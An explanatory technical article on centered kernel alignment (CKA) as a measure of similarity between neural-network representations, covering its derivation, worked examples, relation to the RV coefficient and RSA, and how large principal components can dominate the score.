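# Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA): What It Measures and How It Can Mislead

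## What CKA computes and why it was adopted

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a statistic that measures how similarly two systems represent the same inputs. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that both systems arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and overall size. Machine-learning researchers use it to compare layers of artificial neural networks, within one network or between networks with different designs, and neuroscientists use it to compare these networks with brain recordings. The formula dates back to 1970s statistics, but it became popular after Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

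Suppose two image classifiers receive the same thousand photographs. A layer in each network turns every photograph into a list of numbers, one per unit, and we want to know how similar the two sets of lists are. We can't usefully compare them entry by entry, because training starts from random weights, so unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in the other. The lists may also differ in length. This mismatch is worse with brain data, where an experimenter may compare a few hundred recorded neurons with a layer of thousands of units.

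CKA compares two systems without matching their features. It measures how similar every pair of photographs is within each system, then compares the two sets of similarities. The score goes up if two photographs of dogs lie close together and far from a photograph of a truck in both systems, regardless of which units carry the information.

### The calculation step by step

Each system has a representation matrix with one row per input and one column per feature. A feature can be a network unit, a recorded neuron or a voxel (a small volume of tissue in a brain scan). The two matrices, X and Y, both have n rows, with the inputs in the same order. X has d columns, and Y may have a different number.

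CKA computes a Gram matrix from each representation matrix, which is an n-by-n table of the similarities between every pair of inputs within one system. Linear CKA measures similarity with the dot product, which multiplies two rows feature by feature and sums the results, so the Gram matrices are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. K and L are the same size even if the systems have different numbers of features, so one can compare them directly.

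CKA centres the representations before comparing them. It subtracts each column's mean over the inputs from that column of X, and does the same for Y. Centring the Gram matrix K directly gives the same result. This means subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each entry, then adding back the mean of the whole matrix. In matrix form, the centred Gram matrix is HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/n, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones.

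The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) then measures the agreement between the two centred tables. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, up to a constant:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A pair of inputs raises the trace if its similarity is above average in both systems or below average in both, and lowers it if its similarity is above average in one and below average in the other.

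HSIC has no fixed scale. Doubling every activation in X multiplies K by four, and HSIC with it. CKA divides this out:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

A representation compared with itself now scores exactly 1. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, each treated as a vector of n² numbers. It cannot be negative, because the summed product of two Gram matrices always equals a sum of squares (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012, *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*). For the same reason, the standard formula stays above zero for unrelated data when n is finite. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, therefore recommend a debiased estimator of HSIC, especially when n is smaller than d.

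### An example with four inputs

Suppose two systems each represent the same four inputs with a single feature. The first system's feature is x = (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4. The second system's feature is y = (1, −1, 1, −1), which separates inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4. Both features already average zero. A third system has both features, so its representation matrix is [x, y]. The rows of the three Gram matrices are as follows.

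| Input | Gram matrix of x | Gram matrix of y | Gram matrix of [x, y] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2, 0, 0, −2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 2, −2, 0 |
| 3 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, −2, 2, 0 |
| 4 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | −2, 0, 0, 2 |

To compare x with y, we multiply their tables entry by entry and add up the products. The first row sums to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, and so does every other row, so HSIC and CKA are both 0. Knowing which group an input belongs to under x doesn't help predict its group under y.

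When x is compared with [x, y], each row contributes 4, for a total of 16. The squared entries of the Gram matrix sum to 16 for x and 32 for [x, y]. The factor (n − 1)² = 9 cancels, so CKA is 16 / √(16 × 32) = 0.71.

The system [x, y] contains all of x, so a regression could predict x from it perfectly. The CKA score between x and [x, y] is still well below 1 because CKA is symmetric, and anything in [x, y] that is missing from x lowers the score.

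The example also shows why centring is needed. Adding 10 to every value of x and y, as if both features had a high resting level, doesn't change how the inputs are grouped. Without centring, though, it raises the cosine between the two Gram matrices from 0 to 0.98, because every dot product is now close to 100. Centring brings the cosine back to 0.

### The feature-space formula and the Gaussian variant

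Linear CKA has a second form that bypasses the Gram matrices. For centred X and Y,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M (the Frobenius norm). Apart from a constant, the numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of X and every feature of Y. Agreement between similarity tables and covariance between features are thus the same quantity. The choice of formula is a matter of convenience: with many inputs and few features the feature-space version needs much smaller tables, and with few inputs and many features the Gram version does. If each system has just one feature, the score is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient, so a correlation of 0.5 becomes a CKA of 0.25.

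Dot products are not the only possible similarity. RBF CKA (for "radial basis function") keeps every later step and replaces the dot product with a Gaussian function of the distance between two inputs,

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp( −‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

where xᵢ is the row of input i. The bandwidth σ sets how local the comparison is. With a small σ only near neighbours count as similar at all, and with a large σ the differences among long distances matter too. In the four-input example, x against [x, y] scores 0.71 with a very wide bandwidth, as it does under linear CKA, and the score falls towards 0.58 as the bandwidth shrinks. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that rescaling a whole representation leaves the score alone.

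The Gaussian version can detect relations that linear CKA misses. The column (−3, −1, 1, 3) and the column of its squares, (9, 1, 1, 9), have zero covariance, so their linear CKA is 0 even though the first completely determines the second. With Gaussian similarities, the true HSIC is zero only if the two sets of variables are independent. CKNNA makes the comparison local more drastically, by keeping only pairs of inputs that are mutual nearest neighbours in both systems.

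### Earlier versions of the same statistic

Linear CKA has the same formula as the RV coefficient, which Yves Escoufier introduced in the early 1970s, more than forty years before CKA was applied to neural networks. The RV coefficient measures association between two tables of data on the same samples. In *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review*, Josse and Holmes (2013) describe its use in sensory analysis, where one table might hold tasters' scores for a set of wines and the other their chemical measurements. They also found that researchers in the fields concerned rarely read each other's work, and that papers on HSIC and related kernel measures seem to have overlooked the RV literature "despite many common features". Kornblith and colleagues do note that linear CKA is equivalent to the RV coefficient.

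The name "alignment" comes from machine learning. In *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001), Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues wanted a computationally efficient way to choose a kernel, the similarity function that classifiers such as support vector machines rely on. Their ideal kernel for a two-class problem gives +1 to two inputs of the same class and −1 to two inputs of different classes. They scored a candidate kernel by the cosine between its Gram matrix and the ideal kernel's, without centring either matrix.

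Cortes and colleagues showed that omitting centring matters. In their example, a fraction α of the points sits at (−1, 0) with the label −1, and the rest sit at (1, 0) with the label +1. Any classifier can separate them. For the kernel they consider, the uncentred alignment is √(α² + (1 − α)²), which changes with the class proportions and is only 0.71 when the classes are balanced. Centred alignment is 1 whatever the proportions. They also measured how well each kind of alignment correlated with the accuracy of real kernels on five datasets. With centring, the correlation was at least 0.94 on all five datasets. Without it, the correlation was similar on three of them, somewhat lower on a fourth (0.86 against 0.96), and −0.45 on the "splice" dataset.

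Neuroscientists developed nearly the same procedure, called representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each of two systems, they tabulate the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli, and then they correlate the two tables. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proved that RSA with squared Euclidean distances is exactly linear CKA if the distance tables are centred and compared by cosine. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Centring removes the first two terms, since one is constant along each row and the other along each column, and the factor of −2 cancels in the cosine. Josse and Holmes had written the RV coefficient in this distance form a decade earlier.

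Most RSA studies do not centre, so their scores differ from CKA. Williams gives a case with three stimuli where CKA is 0 and uncentred RSA is about 1/3, and adds that this is the lowest uncentred score possible for three points in a plane. For x and y in the four-input example, uncentred RSA gives 0.5 where CKA gives 0. The equivalence also does not extend to the common versions of RSA that compare the ranks of distances.

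### Which transformations leave the score unchanged

Choosing a similarity measure means choosing which differences to ignore. Linear CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated or reflected (reordering its units is a special case), multiplied by a nonzero constant, or shifted by the same vector for every input. Rotations and reflections preserve all the dot products in the Gram matrix, normalisation removes overall scale, and centring removes a common shift. For example, rotating [x, y] by 45 degrees gives the columns (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) and (0, 1.41, −1.41, 0). Neither column now equals x, but the Gram matrix is unchanged, so the score against x is still 0.71.

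Stretching some directions more than others changes the CKA score. Doubling the y column of [x, y] lowers the matrix's CKA with x from 0.71 to 0.24, while halving the original column instead raises it to 0.97. An ordinary preprocessing choice, such as whether to scale every feature to unit variance, can therefore change the score substantially.

Two further terms describe such stretching. A principal component is a direction in feature space along which the data vary, ranked by how much variance it carries. The participation ratio condenses these variances into an effective number of dimensions:

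participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the components. It equals 1 when one component carries all the variance and d when all d components carry the same amount. For x it is 1 and for [x, y] it is 2. With the y column doubled, one component has four times the variance of the other, and the ratio falls to 1.47. Josse and Holmes treat it as a measure of a data table's complexity, and it helps to determine how high unrelated data score.

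Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity measure should not react to stretching. The next layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so if we transform the activations by any invertible matrix A, we can multiply the weights by the inverse of A and the network's output stays the same. On this view, two representations that differ only by an invertible linear map are equivalent and should get a perfect similarity score.

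Kornblith and colleagues proved a theorem about any similarity measure s that stays the same under invertible linear maps of its first argument. Let X and Y be two representation matrices with n rows and d columns, both of rank n, which requires d to be at least n. Then X and Y have the same similarity to every representation Z, that is, s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

The proof extends X, which has n linearly independent rows, to an invertible d-by-d matrix X′ by adding d − n rows orthogonal to the existing ones, and extends Y to Y′ in the same way. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. So an invertible linear map carries any such representation onto any other, and a measure that disregards those maps cannot distinguish them. The same problem arises in small examples. With four inputs, every centred column is a linear combination of x, y and (1, −1, −1, 1), so a linear regression on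 these three features fits any target perfectly. This is a practical problem because convolutional networks often have layers with more units than the dataset has images.

They also argue that scale is meaningful because of how networks train. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is sensitive to stretching, since in the linear case it learns first along the directions of largest variance. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar large principal components, so the relative size of directions carries information that a fully invariant measure discards. This argument doesn't refute Raghu's observation that the next layer can undo any invertible stretch, and CKA still registers such a stretch as a difference.

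Because CKA is invariant to rotation, it can also miss differences that matter. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating those embeddings destroys the meaning of the axes but does not change CKA.

### The test that set CKA apart

Choosing among similarity measures requires cases with a known answer. Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test using networks of identical design trained from different random starting weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer in the same position in another. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how often each measure matched layers correctly. The test used the first nine of each network's ten layers, so random guessing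 would succeed about 11% of the time.

The main competitors were based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the features in each representation so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. It is invariant to all invertible linear maps. SVCCA first discards the smallest principal components, here keeping 99% of the variance. PWCCA weights each correlation by how much of the original representation it accounts for. Linear regression instead predicts one representation from the other and reports the share of variance explained.

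| Measure | Layers matched correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear HSIC, without normalisation | 22.2 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 99.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 | 99.3 |

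Most of the CCA-based methods did no better than guessing. Linear HSIC also did much worse than linear CKA, though the two differ only in CKA's final division. HSIC grows with the size of the activations, so a layer with large values can come out as the best match for layers it does not resemble.

The advantage did not hold for Transformers, the design behind today's language models. In the same work, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten English-to-German translation models and matched the 12 sublayers of their encoders (the part that reads the source sentence) across models. Every measure passed this test. Depending on where in the sublayer they took the activations, linear CKA matched 74% to 96% of sublayers correctly, and CCA with squared correlations matched 88% to 95%. At the sublayer's final output, linear CKA matched 73.6% and CCA 95.2%. RBF CKA with σ at 0.4 of the median distance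 was more reliable, matching 89% to 98%.

The test is also limited because it depends only on which layer scores highest, so a measure can pass even if all its values are too high or too low. The 99.3% result shows that linear CKA ranked the layers of those networks correctly, but not what a score such as 0.8 means on its own. The paper calls measuring similarity between representations "an ill-defined problem" because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a measure should focus on.

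The maps that Kornblith and colleagues made with CKA probably did as much for its adoption as the matching test. A CKA map is a grid of scores for every pair of layers, within one network or between two, and it lets a researcher look at a whole network at once. They drew these maps for networks in which they had repeated the layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth raised accuracy from 94.1% to 95.0%, but at eight times the depth it fell to 91.9%, and the map showed more than half of that network's layers as nearly identical to the last one. They checked this by training a probe on each layer. A probe is a simple classifier, here a logistic regression, that tests what information can be read from a representation. In the shallower networks the probes improved steadily with depth. In the deepest one they stopped improving less than halfway through, which was independent evidence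 that the later layers were adding nothing.

Other plots in the paper suggested that wider networks learn more similar representations, and that networks trained on CIFAR-10 resemble those trained on CIFAR-100 in their early layers. CKA between trained and untrained networks was much lower. CKA also matched layers sensibly across networks of different design and depth, where the other measures showed no clear pattern.

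Linear CKA is also convenient because it has no settings to tune, accepts representations of different widths and takes a few lines of code. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes it as particularly simple and widely used. Williams counted more than 1,600 citations of the 2019 paper by 2025. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) ranks CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing neural representations.

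CKA is now used for much more than matching layers. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) uses linear CKA and regression to examine whether such scores can identify the right model of a neural system. *RL's Razor* (2025) uses CKA to study why fine-tuning makes models forget earlier skills, and *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* (2026) applies it to models that predict how atoms interact. Some researchers also use 1 − CKA as the distance to minimize in knowledge distillation, where a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". According to *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025), practitioners almost always choose the linear kernel.

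## Why the largest principal components decide the score

Doubling one column of the four-input example changed its CKA score a lot, even though the columns still grouped the inputs in the same way. This happens because linear CKA weights each principal component by its variance, and when the two systems are nearly alike, the weight is close to the variance squared. A component that holds most of the variance can therefore determine the score almost alone.

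### The principal-component formula

Each principal component of a centred representation X has a variance, λᵢ, and a pattern, uᵢ. The pattern is a list of n numbers giving the position of every input along the component, scaled so that the squares sum to 1. The patterns of different components are uncorrelated. Apart from a constant that later cancels, the Gram matrix is a sum of one simple table per component:

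XXᵀ = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …

Y breaks up in the same way into variances μⱼ and patterns vⱼ. For the single tables uᵢuᵢᵀ and vⱼvⱼᵀ, the sum of products in HSIC is (uᵢ · vⱼ)², the squared overlap of the two patterns, which is 1 if they agree up to sign and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Summing over all pairs gives the numerator of CKA. The denominator compares each representation with itself, so every overlap is 1 or 0 and only squared variances remain:

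CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

Kornblith and colleagues gave this form and noted that CCA's mean squared correlation is the same double sum without the variances, divided by the number of features in the narrower representation. CKA is in effect CCA with each pair of components weighted by their variances.

Because the weight is a product, a pair adds much to the score only if both of its components have large variance. Suppose two systems share the same two components exactly, but the variances are 100 and 1 in the first system and 1 and 100 in the second. The two matching pairs each contribute 100 to the numerator, for a total of 200, and the denominator is 10,001. CKA is therefore 0.02, even though rescaling the two axes would turn either system into the other.

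When we compare a representation with an altered copy of itself, each unaltered component has the same variance, λᵢ, on both sides and contributes λᵢ². A component with ten times the variance of another therefore contributes a hundred times as much.

The four-input example works the same way. The components of [x, y] are x and y, each with variance 1, and only x overlaps with the single component of the other system. The score is 1/√(1 + 1) = 0.71. Doubling the x column raises its variance to 4, and the score becomes 4/√(16 + 1) = 0.97. The y column still splits the inputs as before, but it now accounts for a fifth of the variance and only a seventeenth of the sum of squared variances.

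### One large component and twenty small ones

The effect grows with the number of components. If a representation has one component of variance 100 and twenty of variance 1, the total variance is 120 and the sum of the squared variances is 10,020. The participation ratio is then 120²/10,020 ≈ 1.44, so by that measure the representation has little more than one dimension.

Deleting all twenty small components removes a sixth of the variance. The CKA between what is left and the original is

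100 × 100 / (√10,020 × 100) = 0.999

Keeping only the large component gives a CKA close to 1, so a reader who saw only the score would think the two representations were the same, even though twenty of the twenty-one distinctions among the inputs in the original are gone. Deleting the large component and keeping the twenty small ones gives a CKA of 0.04.

In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) applied this second kind of deletion to a representation whose component variances followed a power law. Removing only the first component cut CKA with the original to 0.27, so by the formula that component held about 93% of the summed squared variances. The remainder still contained consistent structure. When Raju split its features at random into two halves, the distances between inputs in one half had a rank correlation of 0.95 with those in the other.

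High variance can also hide a similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyzes a copy that contains the whole original representation plus strong, unrelated noise spread over very many features. As the noise grows, the CKA between the original and the copy falls to the order of √(d/n) at most, where d is the number of features in the original and n is the number of inputs. With ten features and a thousand inputs, that is about 0.1, although a regression could still recover the original from the copy if the noise did not overlap the original's directions.

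### Normalised Bures similarity

Other measures also favour large components, but less steeply. Procrustes similarity measures how well one representation can be rotated and rescaled onto another. Its cosine form is normalised Bures similarity (NBS), which Shuai Tang and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2020. NBS finds the rotation that brings Y closest to X and reports the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. In a formula,

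NBS(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / √( ‖XXᵀ‖∗ · ‖YYᵀ‖∗ )

where ‖M‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of M. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions.) The Frobenius norm in CKA squares the singular values before adding them up, and the nuclear norm does not.

The consequence is easiest to see when both systems have the same components with different variances. The two scores are then

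CKA = Σ λᵢμᵢ / √( Σ λᵢ² · Σ μᵢ² )

NBS = Σ √(λᵢμᵢ) / √( Σ λᵢ · Σ μᵢ )

CKA multiplies the variances, while NBS multiplies their square roots. When the full representation is compared with the version without its twenty small components, NBS is 100/√(120 × 100) = 0.91, compared with 0.999 for CKA. For the two systems with variances of 100 and 1 in opposite order, NBS is 0.20 and CKA is 0.02.

Many studies report an angle instead of its cosine, which spreads out scores near 1. In the deletion example, the angular Procrustes score, 1 − (2/π) arccos(NBS), is 0.73. CKA is 0.999, or 0.97 after the same conversion. The conversion never changes which of two comparisons scores higher, but it accounts for part of the gap between the Procrustes score of 0.73 and the unconverted CKA of 0.999.

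### How fast each score falls when one component changes

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives how sensitive CKA and NBS are to a single component. The authors copy a dataset X and replace component k in the copy with random noise of equal variance. Everything else stays the same, including the directions in feature space, so the copy keeps the original variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on.

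In the principal-component formula, every unaltered pattern has an overlap of 1 with itself and 0 with the other original patterns. The noise pattern is random, so its squared overlap with any original pattern is around 1/n, and Cloos and colleagues set it to zero for large n. The numerator keeps λᵢ² for every component except k, and the denominator is the full sum:

CKA ≈ Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ² = 1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

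For NBS, the matrix inside the nuclear norm has entries √λᵢ √λⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ). With the same approximation it becomes diagonal, with λᵢ in every position except k, where it has zero. The nuclear norm adds up the diagonal:

NBS ≈ Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ = 1 − λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ

NBS thus falls by the component's share of the variance, and CKA falls by its share of the squared variance. To check the approximation, Cloos and colleagues perturbed one component at a time in five sets of electrode recordings from visual, frontal and motor areas in monkeys. The measured scores closely followed the predicted curves, a straight line for NBS and a parabola for CKA.

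The same reasoning applies to several components at once, and to CCA, which weights all components equally. The table shows the results for the representation with one large and twenty small components, assuming n is large.

| Components replaced by noise | CCA, mean squared correlation | NBS | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small component | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| All twenty small components | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.998 |
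| The large component | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.002 |

Replacing a component with noise lowers the score more than deleting it, because the noise adds variance to the copy. For both measures, the score after deletion is the square root of the score after replacement, so deleting the twenty components gave an NBS of 0.91 and a CKA of 0.999.

Which column of the table to trust depends on what the small components contain. If they are measurement noise, the CCA score of 0.05 is far too low and the CKA score of 0.998 is about right. But if a task depends on the information they carry, CCA's score is about right and CKA's is far too high. Cloos and colleagues also found that artificial data could score close to 1 against brain recordings without encoding the task variables the way the recordings did.

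### Concentrated variance in trained networks

How much this matters in practice depends on how unevenly real networks spread their variance. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found an extreme case in image classifiers, reported in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* The CKA maps of very wide or very deep networks contained a large bright block, a run of consecutive layers that all scored as nearly identical. In those layers, the first component explained most of the variance. As its share approaches 1, the other terms of the formula vanish and CKA approaches (u₁ · v₁)², the squared overlap of the two first components. To test this explanation, Nguyen et al. removed the first component from every layer and recomputed the map, and the block nearly disappeared.

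Some language models are just as lopsided. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the first component holds 97% of the variance in GPT-2, 92% in Pythia-160M and 96% in Pythia-1.4B, all small models that researchers often study. At 97%, the first component accounts for at least 99.8% of the summed squared variances, however the rest is distributed. If we replaced everything else in the representation with noise, its CKA with the original would stay above 0.99. Without a single outlier token position, the first component's share drops to 4% in GPT-2, but only to 88% in Pythia-160M.

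*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower figures. The largest hidden dimension holds about 9% of the variance on average (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together hold about 19%. These figures are for individual hidden dimensions, or channels, while a principal component can combine many channels. The first component always holds at least as much variance as the largest channel and may hold far more, so the two sets of numbers do not conflict.

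In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) asked which components drive CKA between the layers of chat models. For each layer, they computed the average CKA with its neighbouring layers, using each prompt's last-token representation. They then kept only the top one, three or ten components of each layer and used CCA to measure how well these matched the neighbours' top components.

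In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first component hardly changed from layer to layer, so it could not explain the dips in CKA. The top three components followed the CKA curve, with sharp drops at layers 4 and 12, but the top ten did not. Across five datasets, the rank correlation between the top-three curve and the CKA curve was 0.88 to 0.94 for the 13-billion-parameter model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.86 to 0.95 on four datasets but only 0.41 on the fifth, Alpaca, where using four components raised the correlation to 0.79.

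This is weaker evidence than removing a component and recomputing the score, as Nguyen and colleagues did, because two curves can rise and fall together for other reasons and the best number of components varied with the dataset. The result still agrees with the formula. Liu and colleagues observed that the largest variances in these models were nearly equal, and in that case one stable component cannot keep the score high while the next two change.

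### Removing the largest channels first

Several papers from 2026 treat the largest channels as a nuisance and delete them before computing CKA. *HAWK* (2026) speeds up models that process images and text by having a small draft model propose tokens for the main model to check. The draft model reads some of the main model's layers, and CKA helps to choose them. In the main model, SmolVLM-256M, one channel carried most of the variance from block 11 onward, and linear CKA between any two adjacent layers in blocks 11 to 28 was 1.000, so the scores could not help in choosing between those layers.

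The developers removed the 32 channels with the highest variance, the same 32 in every layer. CKA then separated the layers well enough for the developers to divide them into three regions and pick representatives from each. The chosen layers worked slightly better than evenly spaced ones, averaging 3.24 tokens per check instead of 3.17.

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LastOPD* while training a small language model to imitate a larger one. Before any training, the middle layers of the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the teacher, Qwen3-4B, had a CKA of 0.99, even though the student solved 24% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, and the teacher solved 83%. A few channels with very large activations produced the high CKA. The largest channel was 47 times the size of the median channel in the student and 57 times in the teacher.

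Yang and colleagues removed the top 1% of channels from each model, 20 in the student and 25 in the teacher, and recomputed the map. Before this, many student layers had matched the same few teacher layers. Afterwards, the best matches lay closer to the diagonal, which pairs layers at the same relative depth, but the correspondence was still poor. Teacher layers 16 to 26 were not the best match for any student layer, and the last layers of the two models scored only 0.38.

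They also tried leaving these channels out of a training loss that pulled the student's internal states towards the teacher's. Accuracy fell from 11% to 6%, whereas it should have risen if the channels were only a distraction. The loss was not CKA, so the experiment doesn't test the score directly, but it suggests that a channel can inflate a similarity score and still matter to the network.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how typing errors and other corruptions spread through GPT-2. Before comparing clean with corrupted text, they ranked the channels by variance on the clean text and removed the same five from both sides.

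There is no agreed rule for how many channels to delete or how to choose them. Studies have deleted 32 channels, 1% of channels or five channels, and Yang and colleagues ranked channels by average size while the others used variance. Deleting channels also makes the score depend on rotations, which linear CKA otherwise ignores. A rotation can spread one large component over hundreds of channels, and deleting five of them would then barely reduce it. Removing principal components, as Nguyen and colleagues did, avoids this problem. With either method, the largest remaining components then dominate the score, so CKA scores computed after a deletion are comparable only if they used the same deletion.

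### The case for weighting by variance

Kornblith and colleagues chose the weighting because separately trained networks share their large components. Without it, two networks that match only in their large components would get the same score as two that match only in their small ones.

One experiment compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained from different random weights by applying the Gram matrix of one to the component patterns of the other. If the networks share a component, both Gram matrices should scale its pattern by about the same amount without changing its direction. This held for the components with the largest variance but not for most of the rest. In the layer before the output, the networks shared about ten dimensions, which is also the number of classes. This suggests that the small components of those networks were mostly specific to one training run, and that counting them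 equally would have hidden the similarity between the large ones.

The layer-matching test on convolutional networks also suggests that the weighting of principal components matters. Linear CKA outperformed CCA with squared correlations, which did no better than guessing, and the two methods differ mainly in this weighting. On Transformers, the weighting gave linear CKA no such advantage.

The handful of large components that determine CKA can be informative in language models too. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned several chat models and then restored the original weights, a few neighbouring layers at a time, to see where the loss rose most. In the two Llama-2 chat models, it tended to rise most in the layers that had the lowest CKA to their neighbours before fine-tuning, with rank correlations between −0.81 and −0.90. The base model, which had no chat training, showed little or no such relation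 (−0.31 to 0.15).

Weights show a similar regularity. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) found that image classifiers trained on different datasets have similar leading weight components across a range of layers. Networks trained on randomly assigned labels learned quite different components from networks trained on true labels. This supports CKA indirectly, because CKA compares activations rather than weights.

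In brain recordings, variance is only a rough guide to what is reproducible. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) measures how well the high-variance components of brain responses to images capture the signal that recurs when the same image is shown again. They captured some of it, but less than predictions from repeated trials or from another person's brain did. Down-weighting the small components therefore discards some signal along with the noise.

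The argument from reproducibility also fails for some of the networks most dominated by one component. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) compared copies of the image classifiers with the bright blocks, each trained from different random weights. Within each network, the dominant first component was nearly the same throughout the block, but it differed strongly between networks. It singled out images with blue backgrounds in one copy and images with white backgrounds in another.

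## High scores that miss what the task needs

CKA gives little weight to small components, so a representation can lose information that a task needs and still score close to 1. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this by deleting components from a language model's representations until CKA fell noticeably. Cloos and colleagues instead adjusted random numbers until they had a high CKA with brain recordings.

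### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues treat a similarity measure as a diagnostic test for deciding whether two representations are essentially the same or importantly different. The test needs both sensitivity, so that the score falls when a change affects what the network can do, and specificity, so that the score stays the same when a change makes no difference. Specificity alone is not enough, because a measure that always returned 1 would be perfectly specific but could not detect any change.

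Applying these criteria requires changes whose importance is already known. To test specificity, Ding and colleagues varied the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. Networks that differ only in their seed make highly correlated predictions on familiar data, so their matching layers should count as similar. To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components and used a probe to measure how much information was lost.

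They mainly tested BERT base, a 2018 language model with 12 layers of 768 units each, feeding sentences from a standard collection to ten copies with different seeds. CKA did well on specificity. Averaged over five pairs of networks, layer 7 of one network was closer under CKA to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. Procrustes similarity separated layers only when they were four or five positions apart. PWCCA, the weighted form of CCA, did worst, with the two copies of layer 7 further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in the same network.

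### Deleting components from BERT

For the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues deleted the components of one layer's representation one after another, starting with the smallest. They compared each reduced version with the intact one. They also trained a linear probe on the reduced version to classify sentences from a sentiment dataset as positive or negative, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

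They then counted a drop in the score as a detection if it was at least as large as the average dissimilarity between networks with different seeds, calculated separately for each measure. This threshold is sensible because anyone comparing two separately trained networks will see at least that much variation anyway, so a smaller change from deleting components can't be distinguished from the effect of ordinary retraining.

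In BERT's last layer, the probe reached 80% before any deletion. The table shows where each measure crossed its threshold.

| Measure | Components deleted at the threshold | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

When 97% of the 768 components had been deleted, leaving about 23, the probe had lost 17 of its 30 percentage points of accuracy above guessing. CKA was only beginning to show more change than a new seed would cause. This delay follows from the variance formula, because the smallest components contribute almost nothing to the sum of squared variances.

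PWCCA crossed its threshold after the fewest deletions, even though its large distances between seeds made that threshold high. A limitation of the percentages is that they count components rather than variance. The 23 remaining components may hold most of the layer's variance, in which case a CKA near 1 correctly reflects how much variance is intact. The probe shows that these components were not enough to preserve the sentiment information.

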